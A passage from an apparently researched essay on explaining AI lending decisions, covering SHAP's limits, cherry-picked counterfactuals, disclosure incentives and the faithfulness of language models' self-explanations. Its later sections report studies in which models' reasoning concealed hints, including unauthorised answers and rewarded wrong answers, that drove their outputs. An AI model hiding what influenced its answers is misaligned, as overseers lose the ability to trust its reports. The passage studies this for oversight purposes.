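Some short explanations fail for a reason largely unrelated to their length. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies attribution methods that are "complete" and "linear", including SHAP. "Complete" is used more narrowly here than in the rest of this section, and means only that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. "Linear" means that if the inputs do not interact, each one gets the attribution it would have had on its own.

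An applicant cannot learn from these properties what would happen if she earned more, even though they sound desirable. Suppose two models score people on income alone.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score at her income, £30,000 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average score of all applicants | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| SHAP value for her income | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Score at £31,000 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Income is the only input, so its SHAP value must equal the difference between her score and the average. That difference is the same in both models, although a pay rise would help her under one and hurt her under the other.

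Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen with any class of models flexible enough to bend where needed, which includes most neural networks. For any behavior near her income and any attribution, the class contains a model that has both. Someone who sees only the attribution is therefore not guaranteed to do better than random guessing at whether more income would help. The proof assumes that the input can take many values and that the comparison group includes people whose incomes are some distance from hers. Both assumptions usually hold for loan applications.

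The guarantee fails because it would have to hold for every model in the class, but a bank's actual model might be better behaved than the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets and tested whether the attributions correctly predicted if increasing or decreasing an input would raise the output. SHAP and a related method, integrated gradients, did little better than guessing. LIME and gradient-based methods could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images. These experiments used neural networks, so they do not show how well SHAP would do on the decision-tree models that lenders also use.

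A bank can avoid the problem by running its model again with a different income. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend repeated runs of this kind once someone has specified the question. The answer, "£1,000 more would have raised your score by 0.02", is as short as an attribution and exactly true. Sovrano and colleagues give SHAP full marks for faithfulness, but SHAP can divide up a score with perfect accuracy and still mislead an applicant who takes the division as advice.

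### Building a readable model from the start

All these limits apply to explaining a complex model that someone has already decided to use. In the 2019 *Nature Machine Intelligence* version of her paper, Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions usually don't require such a model. She reports that simple and complex methods often perform about equally on well-prepared tabular data, such as a bank's loan records. This contradicts the common assumption that a readable model must be less accurate.

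One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. On data from Florida, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. She also argues that such results can be expected when the data allow many different models to perform almost equally well, because at least one of those models is likely to be simple.

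Another reason may be that repayment depends on many things that no application form records, such as a future illness or redundancy. Even the best possible model will then make many mistakes, and a complex model may find little that a simple one misses. Suzuki and Wang's inequality puts no limit on short explanations in this situation.

Rudin's examples show that a readable model can be as accurate as an opaque one, but not that this is always so. Even a small difference can matter, since one percentage point of accuracy on the 396,000 LendingClub loans would amount to nearly 4,000 decisions. Rudin also acknowledges that a good readable model can take more expert work to build. A bank can find out whether it would lose accuracy only by building a readable model and comparing it with the opaque one. Rudin proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if a readable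 one performs as well. This leaves open what to do if none does, which is discussed in the later section on whether every acceptable system must be explainable.

In *Explainable AI Policy*, written for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024) turn the argument into recommendations for governments. They complain that policies on explainability rarely distinguish models that people can read from opaque ones with post-hoc explanations, which they call "guestimates". They want policy makers to define "no-go" zones for post-hoc explanations, depending on the type of use and its impact, and to consider compulsory audits and certification for high-impact systems.

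Witzel and colleagues also accept that even a simple weighted sum becomes unreadable with 50 or 100 terms. Their solution is to choose a few inputs, usually between three and seven, before building the model. They say the developer can then always build an interpretable model, whatever the algorithm.

That claim is much stronger than Rudin's, and the evidence for it is thin. Witzel and colleagues run PolyML, the company that developed the selection method they recommend, and they rely largely on their own experience that two or three inputs usually provide most of the predictive power. Using fewer inputs helps, because people can plot how a score depends on two or three of them. But a neural network with seven inputs can still combine them in ways that nobody can read from its weights, so people may know which inputs went into a decision without knowing how the model used them.

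### How far the argument reaches for language models

Witzel and colleagues leave generative AI out of their proposals, and Rudin's evidence from tabular data does not extend to it. No known model writes general text as well as a large language model and is also small enough to read. Suzuki and Wang's hypothesis would explain this, because it implies that if good text is complex in their sense, a model that writes it well cannot have a description that is both short and complete. The advice to build a readable model instead is therefore not yet practical for a chatbot or a program that drafts letters.

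But a bank that uses a language model to score loans is using billions of weights to turn about twenty facts into one number. Rudin's challenge applies to that task whatever method the bank uses, and the bank should have to show that a scoring sheet would do worse. It could still use the language model to extract figures from payslips and bank statements for the scoring sheet. Nobody could fully explain how the model extracted a figure from a payslip, but the applicant could check the figure against the payslip and redo the sum.

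## How the provider's interests shape what observers are told

When a bank uses a model too complex to understand to refuse a loan, it has to choose an explanation to send the applicant. The bank also has a stake in what she learns, because she might use a true explanation to sue.

### Cooperative and adversarial settings

Bordt and colleagues call a setting cooperative if the provider and the recipient of an explanation share an aim, and adversarial if their interests are opposed. A company that makes software for detecting skin cancer, for example, works closely with the doctors who use it and wants its explanations to help them. A bank that has refused a loan, however, knows that the applicant may use its explanation to argue that the decision was discriminatory. The bank therefore benefits most from an explanation the applicant cannot contest, whether or not it shows her how the model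 works.

Their argument is that an explanation has to be true to serve its purposes. The applicant may want to decide whether to trust the bank, contest the refusal, or succeed next time, and a false explanation helps with none of these. If the model refused her because of her postcode but the bank says it was her income, she may spend a year earning more and still not get the loan, and she won't know to challenge the use of postcodes.

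Bordt and colleagues then argue that a complex model has no single true reason for its output that an expert could discover. Different methods, settings and comparison groups give different explanations. The bank chooses among them, so it can send her the explanation least harmful to the bank that experts would still accept. A judge who suspects this cannot show that another explanation was more correct, because by the same argument none is. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable wherever the provider's interests oppose the recipient's.

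The weakest part of this argument is the claim that there is no true reason. Some explanations are false by any test, and "why did you refuse me?" often has a definite answer once someone specifies the question, as Shanklin and colleagues argue. If a law set the method, the settings and the comparison group, the bank would lose most of its choice over the explanation. But neither European nor American law does this, and the rest of the argument holds as long as the bank makes these decisions.

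A setting can also be partly cooperative. A bank earns money by lending, so it may be glad to tell an applicant that it would lend to her if she earned £45,000, as long as people who earn more really do repay more often. It has no such reason to tell her that it broke the law, so their aims conflict when she wants to contest the decision rather than get advice. Bordt and colleagues also assume that a system's developer and its user typically have the same interests, which is doubtful when a bank rents its model from a developer that wants to keep the details secret.

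### How many explanations a provider can choose from

In 2022 Bordt and colleagues measured this freedom on small public datasets, including German Credit, which records 20 facts about each borrower. With a common type of complex model, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for every person. They also generated counterfactuals for a typical borrower from one model and tried them on a second model that had reached the same decision, and fewer than half worked on both.

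Another test compared two models on diabetes data: a weighted sum of the inputs and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The models agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet SHAP gave different explanations for the two even where they agreed. Both explanations may have been right, since two models can reach the same answer in different ways. But a bank that picks one of two equally good models also picks the explanations its applicants will get, and an outsider would find it hard to argue that it should have picked the other. On breast cancer data, SHAP's explanations of a model that was 96% accurate were hard to tell apart from its explanations of the same kind of model trained on random answers, so a recipient could hardly have told from them whether the model had learned anything.

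Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, ran ten algorithms that search for counterfactuals on one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. One algorithm found none, one changed only the applicant's other investments, one changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, and one changed all fourteen of the facts listed. They also cite research in which most developers settled such disagreements by arbitrary rules, such as personal preference. The explanation an applicant receives can therefore depend on a developer's preference, even if nobody at the bank wants to mislead her.

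A readable model gives the provider less choice in how to explain a decision, but may not remove that choice. Bordt and colleagues expected such models to be harder to manipulate, though they knew of no research that had tested them in an adversarial setting. Even an American lender that uses a scoring sheet can choose which group to compare the applicant with when it states its main reasons, and it loses that choice only if it gives the applicant the whole sheet.

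### What counts as cherry-picking

Choosing among true explanations is unavoidable, so a regulator needs some way to tell an acceptable choice from a dishonest one. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, offer a definition. They start with all the counterfactuals that a provider's models and methods can produce for a person x. The provider's own rule, such as "prefer the one that changes fewest facts", ranks them from best to worst, with a fixed way of breaking ties. An explanation e is cherry-picked if

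$$\mathrm{rank}_x(e) > 1$$

that is, if the provider's rule would have selected a different one.

In one example, a model rejects a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. The bank finds five changes to her file that would have led to approval.

| | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Facts changed | Distance from her file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
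| B | €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| C | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| D | €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| E | €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

If the bank's rule is to change as few facts as possible, it should send her A, but A would show her that gender affected the decision. Suppose the bank instead sends C, which is true of the model but cherry-picked: "With €1,000 more, a permanent job and one more year of age, you would have got the loan."

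If an auditor asks, the bank can defend itself by claiming that its rule was to choose the option with the smallest overall distance from her file, where income and age are each scaled from 0 to 1 and a change of gender or job counts as 1. By that rule, C is closer than A (1.025 against 1.044). Both rules are standard, and an auditor who hears only about the second will find nothing wrong. Hinns and colleagues call this *omittance*, meaning that the provider leaves out part of the procedure it really used. Choosing a test of faithfulness after seeing the results is misleading in the same way.

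Under this definition, what counts as cherry-picking depends heavily on the provider's rule. If a bank had decided in advance never to mention gender, it could send C without cherry-picking. That rule makes sense for advice, because an applicant can't act on a counterfactual about gender, but an auditor looking for discrimination needs the explanations it leaves out. Hinns and colleagues say that whether a rule is sound depends on its use, and they leave that judgement to each field and its regulators. Separate rules for applicants and auditors would probably serve lenders better than a single rule.

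### What an auditor can detect

How much an auditor can find out depends on what the provider hands over. Hinns and colleagues consider three levels of access.

With *full procedural access*, the auditor gets the model, the code, the settings, the stated rule and the random seeds (the starting numbers that make a random search repeatable), and can rerun everything. Hinns and colleagues tried this on a standard dataset about people's incomes. Their simulated provider generated ten counterfactuals for each person and secretly avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to choose by smallest distance, a check of the first ten people exposed it, because some of the explanations were not the closest available. The same check found no discrepancy when the provider claimed to choose by fewest changes, but a check of the first 100 people found 8 for whom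 the stated rule would have selected a better explanation.

The coarser rule hid the selection because many counterfactuals change the same number of facts, so the provider could usually swap one for another that ranked equally well. If 8% is typical for such a case, an auditor who checks ten people at random has a 43% chance of missing the selection (0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.43). To have a 95% chance of finding at least one example, the auditor would have to check 36 people.

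When an audit finds no problems, the auditor learns that the explanations fit the procedure the provider described, but not whether the provider tried other procedures without disclosing them. Bordt and colleagues think that an examiner with access to a system should test its decisions and ignore its explanations.

An auditor with *partial procedural access* lacks something, such as the seeds or the model itself. The auditor might then look for selection in the average quality of the explanations, expecting a provider who avoids certain facts to end up with worse counterfactuals. Hinns and colleagues tested this by varying the seeds, running each version with and without the sensitive facts, and averaging over 500 people. In 25 of 100 matched pairs, the version that avoided sensitive facts needed fewer changes. The search they used stops at the first counterfactual it finds, so a restriction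 can happen to lead it to a shorter one. Random variation was often larger than the effect of selection, which makes average quality nearly useless for detecting selection.

With *explanation-only access*, the auditor has only the letters, perhaps pooled by refused applicants or collected by a journalist. Any explanation could be the best one under some model, method and rule, so the auditor cannot establish cherry-picking without knowing more. Knowing the type of model helps a little. Suppose a bank says that it uses a weighted sum of income and gender, but its letters together imply that it lends only to women who earn more than €50,000 and men who earn less. No weighted sum can produce that pattern, so the bank must have misdescribed its procedure.

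Hinns and colleagues conclude that regulators should limit the provider's choices in advance instead of relying on auditors to catch cherry-picking afterwards. They want providers to disclose all settings and seeds, and to report the length of a search in steps rather than seconds, since a faster computer completes more steps in the same time. If a method involves chance, a policy should fix the seeds beforehand or require an average over several. Software developers should make every source of randomness controllable, and auditors should rerun the declared procedure and test how much small changes alter the results. In banking and other high-stakes fields, shared standards should cover the ranking rule, the facts that a counterfactual may change, the types of model, the explanation methods and the reporting.

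Goethals and colleagues add that the people affected should have a say in choosing the standard method, and that independent auditors should be compulsory. Until governments agree on standards, they would require providers to disclose their method and settings in full. This modest requirement would at least stop a bank from secretly changing its rule from one applicant to the next.

### Why a provider might distort an explanation

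A provider's most obvious motive for shaping explanations is to avoid liability. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) report in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that several studies have found that providers can make explanations hide discrimination. Other legal risks can create the same motive. Goethals and colleagues imagine a self-driving car maker that, after a crash, prefers an explanation that points to human error over one that points to a design fault.

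Goethals and colleagues also describe how providers could profit from explanations. A rejected job applicant might see an advertisement for a Python course next to an explanation that knowing the programming language would have won them an interview. A lender could choose the counterfactual that leads the borrower to the interest rate most profitable for the lender. These scenarios are hypothetical, so they don't show how common such behaviour is. The paper also considers providers who choose explanations with good intentions, for example to avoid reinforcing stereotypes, and doubts that an unregulated company should make that decision for everyone else.

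Protecting trade secrets is a more respectable motive, and EU law lets a court or regulator weigh them against the applicant's rights. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) argues that lenders would not use a model that competitors could easily reconstruct. A competitor who submits enough applications can train a copy nearly as accurate as the original, and detailed explanations reveal even more. The paper proposes a method that produces only faithful explanations while hiding the model's exact boundary between approval and refusal. If such methods work well, secrecy is a reason to tell applicants less, but not to tell them anything false.

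Banks also fear that applicants will game the rules. If people learn that the model favours those with a second savings account, they can open one without becoming any more likely to repay. The model's predictions then get worse, and careful borrowers may pay higher interest rates as a result. But some changes, such as paying off a debt, do make people better borrowers, and a bank has no good reason to hide those from applicants.

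Explanations can also shift blame. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that people who hear a machine's "reasons" may start to hold the machine responsible and pay less attention to the company that built it. A counterfactual can suggest to an applicant that the result was within her control. Staff who use a system may take blame that belongs to its developer because they are closer to the decision. Lima and colleagues cite a study in which people blamed AI systems for bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. That study concerned AI in general, so the idea that explanations increase the effect remains a hypothesis.

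### The honest case for telling applicants less

The best argument for partial disclosure comes from research on strategic learning, which studies people who change their behaviour in response to a model and then apply again. Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, point out that a duty to disclose the whole model could expose a company's work to competitors, overwhelm applicants with detail, and push companies towards simpler models that predict less well. (Rudin's evidence suggests that the last cost is often small in lending.)

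Partial information has a danger of its own, which is that people may act on a wrong guess about the rest. Vo and colleagues describe someone who changes her file from x₀ to x as gaining

$$u(x) = b(x) - c(x_0, x)$$

where b is the benefit of the model's new prediction and c is the cost of making the change. She knows the cost but has to infer the benefit from the explanation. Suppose a customer of a car insurer concludes from an explanation that fitting a tracking device will cut her premium by £200. The device costs £120, so she buys it. If the premium falls by only £80, she is £40 worse off than if she had done nothing.

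They prove that this can happen whenever the company explains its model with a simplified copy, as LIME does, and the copy exaggerates the gain from some helpful change. A sensible person would make the change and regret it if it took more money or effort than the real gain was worth, but less than the exaggerated gain would have been worth. In a simulation of 100 customers, LIME led 95 to make themselves worse off. The simulated model had a single input and a deliberately curved shape, so this figure is not an estimate of how often LIME misleads real borrowers.

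The company can avoid the problem by recommending one change and stating truthfully what the model would then predict: "Fit the device and your premium will fall by £80." The customer compares £80 with £120 and declines. Counterfactual explanations are recommendations of this kind, and Vo and colleagues prove that they can never harm people who follow them when that leaves them better off and otherwise do nothing. The company can also gain a more accurate model. In a test by Vo and colleagues with simulated applicants based on the German Credit data, a program adjusted the model and the recommendations together. The model's accuracy was 0.90 out of 1, compared with 0.84 to 0.86 when fixed rules generated the counterfactuals, although 16% of the applicants did not follow the advice.

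This is a good case for giving applicants short, exact advice without the whole model, but not for letting the bank alone choose the advice. The proof compares following the advice with doing nothing, so a bank could recommend an expensive change that suits it and leave out a cheaper one that would work equally well. The proof also depends on the stated prediction being true, which the applicant can check only after paying for the change.

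### What incentives do to the evidence

An observer may learn very little about a system from an explanation, even a true one. Suppose a regulator examines 200 lending systems, 100 sound and 100 unsound, and each bank supplies an explanation that looks either reassuring or alarming. The explanations are reassuring for 95 of the sound systems and, if banks choose their explanations freely, might be reassuring for 90 of the unsound ones. A reassuring explanation would then raise the chance that a system is sound from 50% to only 95/185, or about 51%.

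Now suppose that strict rules about explanations reduce the second figure to 20%. The regulator receives 95 reassuring explanations from sound systems and 20 from unsound ones, and the chance rises to 95/115, or 83%. In general,

$$\frac{P(\text{sound} \mid \text{reassuring})}{P(\text{unsound} \mid \text{reassuring})} = \frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{unsound})} \times \frac{P(\text{reassuring} \mid \text{sound})}{P(\text{reassuring} \mid \text{unsound})}$$

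The last fraction measures the strength of the evidence, and a value of 1 would mean the explanation provided no evidence. The fraction is 4.75 under the strict rules and about 1.06 without them.

| How often unsound systems yield a reassuring explanation | Chance of soundness after a reassuring explanation | Chance of soundness after an alarming one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 6% |
| 50% | 66% | 9% |
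| 90% | 51% | 33% |

An alarming explanation remains fairly informative even in the bottom row, because a bank rarely sends one when it has a better one to choose. The figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for lenders. But cherry-picking raises the number in the first column without any bank having to say anything false.

Collecting more explanations from the same bank may not help much. Ten independent reassuring explanations would raise the chance of soundness in the bottom row to about 63%, but the explanations are not independent if one compliance department chose them all for the same purpose. An observer who doesn't know the explanations were selected makes a worse mistake, since she might be 83% confident when the evidence justifies 51%.

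Even an honest bank with a sound system can send an accurate explanation and persuade almost nobody, because a competitor with an unsound system could have sent one that looked the same. The honest bank therefore has a reason to look for stronger proof.

### When silence gives a company away

The economists Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in a separate paper the same year, showed that a seller who can prove its claims will often end up revealing everything, including bad news. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, explain that this result depends on how buyers interpret a seller's silence.

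Lenders can have reason to publish their audit grades even when no law requires it. In a simple example, an independent auditor gives five lenders' systems different grades from 1 to 5. Each lender can publish its certificate or keep it private, but none can forge one. If all of them keep quiet, the public assumes that each deserves the average grade of 3, so the lenders with grades of 4 and 5 publish. The public then knows that the remaining lenders have grades of 1, 2 or 3 and assumes the new average of 2, so the lender with a 3 publishes. That lowers the average of the rest to 1.5, and the lender with a 2 publishes too. The lender with a 1 gains nothing by publishing, but the public can infer its grade because the others have all published theirs.

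The reasoning fails if nobody can check the claims. Suppose that instead of publishing certificates, the lenders write their own letters saying "our system is sound and our explanations are faithful". The worst lender can write that letter as easily as the best one, so observers learn nothing about a lender's system from whether it writes one.

Real explanations fall somewhere between a certificate and a letter. Counterfactual C in the earlier table is true, and anyone able to run the model could confirm it. According to the theory, a sceptical applicant should still ask why the bank sent C and assume the worst about what it left out. But she can do that only if she knows what else the bank could have sent, and she does not, because it had 100 or more counterfactuals to choose from. A regulator could solve part of this problem by asking every lender the same narrow question, such as whether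 changing only the applicant's sex would have changed the decision. A bank that refused to answer would then reveal that its answer was unfavourable, much as the worst lender does.

Other conditions can fail even when claims are checkable. Ali and colleagues mention disclosure costs, naive recipients, and uncertainty about whether the company has any evidence to disclose. The last could matter a good deal for AI. A bank that has never tested its model for bias can truthfully report that it has no results, and outsiders cannot distinguish it from a bank hiding bad ones. Banks therefore have a reason not to run the test unless the law requires it. Ali and colleagues also study cases in which someone gains nothing by revealing everything. For example, if a buyer proves how much she values a product, the seller may just raise the price to that amount. Many outcomes are possible in such cases,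 including complete silence.

Naive recipients are also a problem. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which some participants had private information that they could disclose or withhold, but not misstate. They disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the other participants were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback about what had been withheld. A refused applicant usually gets one letter and no feedback, so she is in the position where participants did badly.

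Cryptography can let applicants verify parts of how a bank produces its explanations. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a bank first publishes a code that binds it to one model and, optionally, to fixed settings for LIME. The code does not reveal the model, but the bank cannot change the model undetected. With each decision, the bank supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the applicant's computer confirm that a calculation was correct without seeing the secret data in it. The bank and the applicant each contribute a random number to LIME's sampling, so the bank cannot keep drawing samples until it likes the result. On three standard datasets, a proof for a small neural network took at most a minute and a half to make and about a tenth of a second to check.

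A proof that the bank ran LIME as promised removes several of the choices that worried Bordt and colleagues. The bank can no longer decide with one model and explain with another, or alter the explanation after seeing it. Applicants also no longer have to collect and compare many decisions and explanations, which Yadav and colleagues consider unrealistic for an individual customer. But the proof doesn't show that LIME describes the model well, and a bank could still try many settings before committing to the most flattering ones. To prevent that, someone other than the bank would have to choose the settings.

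### Reputation and penalties

A defender of the banks might reply that lying would hurt their business. Rasmusen (1989), in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, summarises a model by Klein and Leffler in which sellers keep their quality high to protect their future profits. Bordt and colleagues accept a version of this argument for explanations. People come to trust an expert whose explanations repeatedly prove reliable, and an expert who wants to keep that trust has a reason to be truthful. That reason is much weaker for someone who has to explain only once.

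Most refused applicants deal with the bank once and never find out whether its letter was accurate, so a false explanation doesn't hurt the bank's reputation with them. Regulators and investors deal with the same bank for years, so its reputation with them should matter more to it, provided that they can check what it tells them. But a more valuable reputation can also make a bank more tempted to choose an explanation that conceals discrimination by its model, because it would lose more by admitting it.

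Penalties have the same dependence on detection. If a bank cares only about money, a penalty F deters it from a distortion that earns G when

$$pF > G$$

where p is the chance that the bank has to pay. With a 5% chance of detection, a distortion worth €2 million needs a penalty above €40 million. If the bank has to hand back the €2 million as part of that sum, the fine itself must still exceed €38 million. At a 50% chance, €4 million would be enough. Regulators have some way to go, since Bordt and colleagues remarked in 2022 that enforcement of the GDPR was generally low.

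The audit by Hinns and colleagues suggests where a figure like 5% could come from. Suppose an auditor visits one bank in ten and checks ten explanations at each. If 8% of a dishonest bank's explanations reveal the selection, the auditor catches it on 57% of visits, which makes the overall chance 5.7% and the necessary penalty about €35 million. Checking 36 explanations at each bank visited would lower the penalty to about €21 million, and doing so at every bank would lower it to €2.1 million. This assumes that the auditor can rerun the bank's procedure and that the bank's stated rule is the one it really used. An auditor who has only the letters can almost never prove anything, so even a very large penalty has little effect.

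## Explanations that language models give of their own answers

A bank that scores loan applications with a language model can ask the model to explain a refusal, so it does not need SHAP or a search for counterfactuals. This gives the bank fewer chances to pick a flattering explanation, but the model's answer may be false even if nobody at the bank wants to mislead the applicant.

### Why a fluent explanation may not be true of the model

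A language model writes one word at a time. It calculates how likely each possible next word is, given all the text so far, and chooses one. Suppose a bank gives the model a loan application and it writes "Refuse". When the bank asks why, the model produces its answer in the same way, with the refusal and the question now part of the text. "Your debts are high in relation to your income" is a likely continuation whether or not the debts affected the decision.

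The explanation could still be true. While writing it, the model can use the results of its earlier calculations about the application, which may contain some trace of what led to the refusal. But nothing in the process makes the explanation reflect that trace.

Models can also explain answers they never gave. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, researchers told a model the correct answers to questions it had answered wrongly and had it explain those answers step by step. On average, these explanations worked better as examples for later questions than explanations of the original wrong answers did. They may have explained the subject well, but they cannot have described how the model reached its own answer, which was different.

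Training does little to correct this. A model first learns to predict text that people wrote, and people who explain loan refusals usually mention debts and income. Developers then reward it for answers that human raters or automated graders score highly. If graders score "your debts are too high" above "you filled in the form in capital letters", the first explanation becomes more common, even when the capital letters caused the refusal. Graders may well penalise an explanation that misstates the applicant's debts, but they usually can't tell when the debts are real but played no part in the decision. The model therefore gets no direct reward for explanations that match its own computation.

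In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) criticise MARIO, an earlier method for improving explanations that rewards those that help an outside judge predict the correct answer. They argue that this favours persuasive explanations and may discourage a model from disclosing its biases.

### Reasoning before the answer and explanation after it

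Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike an explanation written after the answer, this reasoning can affect the result. If the model writes "monthly debt payments are £1,100 and income is £2,500, so the ratio is 44%", that sentence becomes part of the text from which it calculates its decision.

Cheah and colleagues therefore distinguish *explanatory faithfulness*, which means that an explanation reflects how the model decided, from *causal faithfulness*, which means that the decision depended on the text. Researchers at Anthropic tested causal faithfulness in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham and colleagues, 2023) by cutting a model's reasoning short or inserting a mistake into it. In the loan example, a tester could change 44% to 24% and let the model continue. If the model still refuses the loan,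 it probably was not relying on that calculation.

Visible reasoning can pass this test and still omit a factor that influenced the answer. The model might use the 44% it has written down and also count the applicant's postcode against her without mentioning it.

Outsiders often cannot read a model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists what the main developers offered in May 2026. OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning and withheld the original text. Anthropic could supply the full text or a model-written summary, but several of its models, including Fable and Mythos, omitted the reasoning by default. A bank that rents a model may therefore have only a summary, which is itself generated and could leave out important parts of the reasoning.

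### How a counterfactual test works

A tester can check a self-explanation with an experiment. The tester gives the model a loan application and records the decision, then adds one detail, such as a note that a colleague expects this applicant to default, and runs the model again. If an approval becomes a refusal, the note must have made the difference, because nothing else changed. The tester then checks whether the model's explanation of the refusal mentions the note.

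Cheah and colleagues illustrate this by asking why someone called Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. A model might answer that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If the tester adds that Jordan *secretly* stayed late, the model might answer that Jordan wanted to take the credit. A faithful explanation of the new answer would mention the secrecy.

A fair test must also include details that made no difference, because otherwise a model could do well by mentioning everything. Suppose a tester tries 200 details on a bank's model, and half of them change the decision.

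| | Explanation mentions the detail | Explanation omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Detail changed the decision | 60 | 40 |
| Detail did not change it | 20 | 80 |

The model acknowledges 60% of the details that mattered. To take all four numbers into account, Cheah and colleagues use the correlation between influence and mention, called Phi-CCT. With the cells labelled a, b, c and d from left to right and top to bottom, it is

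$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

which here equals 4,000/9,798, or about 0.41. A perfect model would score 1. A model that mentioned every detail would acknowledge 100% of those that mattered, but Cheah and colleagues would give it a correlation of zero.

The test can detect that a model has left out a cause only if the tester thought to try that cause. A model that always acknowledges a colleague's note might never mention postcodes, even if they affect its answers. Checking for a mention is also crude, because an explanation can mention the note and claim to have disregarded it. Cheah and colleagues cite a more basic objection by Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), who argue that many such tests show only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model computes them.

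### What the first tests found

Turpin and colleagues brought this problem to wide attention in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions from 13 reasoning tasks and asked them to reason step by step. In one version, the prompt began with solved examples in which the right answer was always option A. In another, the user suggested an answer. These biases lowered the models' accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. They read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias. On questions involving social stereotypes, the models also gave stereotyped answers and justified them with other evidence.

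Those models wrote step-by-step reasoning because the prompt asked for it. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether later models, trained specifically to reason at length before answering, were more open about what influenced their answers. The researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 questions with and without a hint. The six kinds of hint included a professor's opinion and a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. The researchers kept the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer to the one it suggested, and checked whether the visible reasoning acknowledged using the hint.

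On average, Claude acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the unauthorised answers, which a supervisor would most want to know about, Claude's rate was 41% and R1's was 19%. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left the hint out (about 2,060 tokens, or pieces of words) than when it acknowledged it (about 1,440), so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

Chen and colleagues also found that rewarding a model for correct answers to hard problems at first made it acknowledge hints more often, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to follow the hint in over 99% of cases, but in five of the six environments their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time. The reward depended only on the answer, so mentioning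 the hint did not increase it.

All the models in these studies are now old, so the percentages do not apply to a system that a bank might buy in late 2026. The studies still show that a model's visible reasoning is not necessarily a record of what caused its answer.

### Whether larger models explain themselves better

A language model can also propose its own counterfactual, such as "on £45,000 I would have approved the loan", and the bank can check this by entering £45,000. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of check to text. The models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and whether one sentence followed from another. Each model gave an answer, edited the text as little as it could to change that answer, and then answered again for the edited text. The explanation counted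 as faithful if the answer changed.

They tested ten models from two open families, LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5, ranging from 1 billion to more than 70 billion weights. Larger models did much better. The correlation between size and success was 0.87, and success rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Larger models were also more likely to edit the words that human annotators had marked as evidence for an answer.

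Plausibility and faithfulness rose together as the models grew, but a change in the prompt could raise one and lower the other. When Kalyvas and colleagues told a model to name the key evidence for its answer before editing the text, its edits became smaller and closer to what the annotators had marked, which made the explanations more plausible to people. But the edits also changed the model's answer less often, which made them less faithful as explanations of the model.

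This evidence about size is encouraging, but it covers only questions with two possible answers. A large edit is also more likely to succeed than a small one, and an applicant needs to know the smallest change that would work. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that models usually proposed changes that worked but were far bigger than necessary. When told to make the smallest possible change, the models often proposed one too small to alter the result. An applicant might be told that she needs £80,000 when £45,000 would be enough, or that £31,000 would be enough when it would not.

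### Training a model to disclose what influenced it

If ordinary training doesn't reward explanations for matching the model's computation, developers could add a reward that does. Cheah and colleagues did so with two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They inserted either a random word or a biased hint, such as a teacher's opinion about the answer, into thousands of questions and recorded whether each insertion changed the model's decision. An explanation earned a reward of 1 if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the decision or omitted one that had not, and 0 otherwise. Half of the insertions in the data had changed the decision, so a model that always mentioned them, or never did, would earn only half the possible reward.

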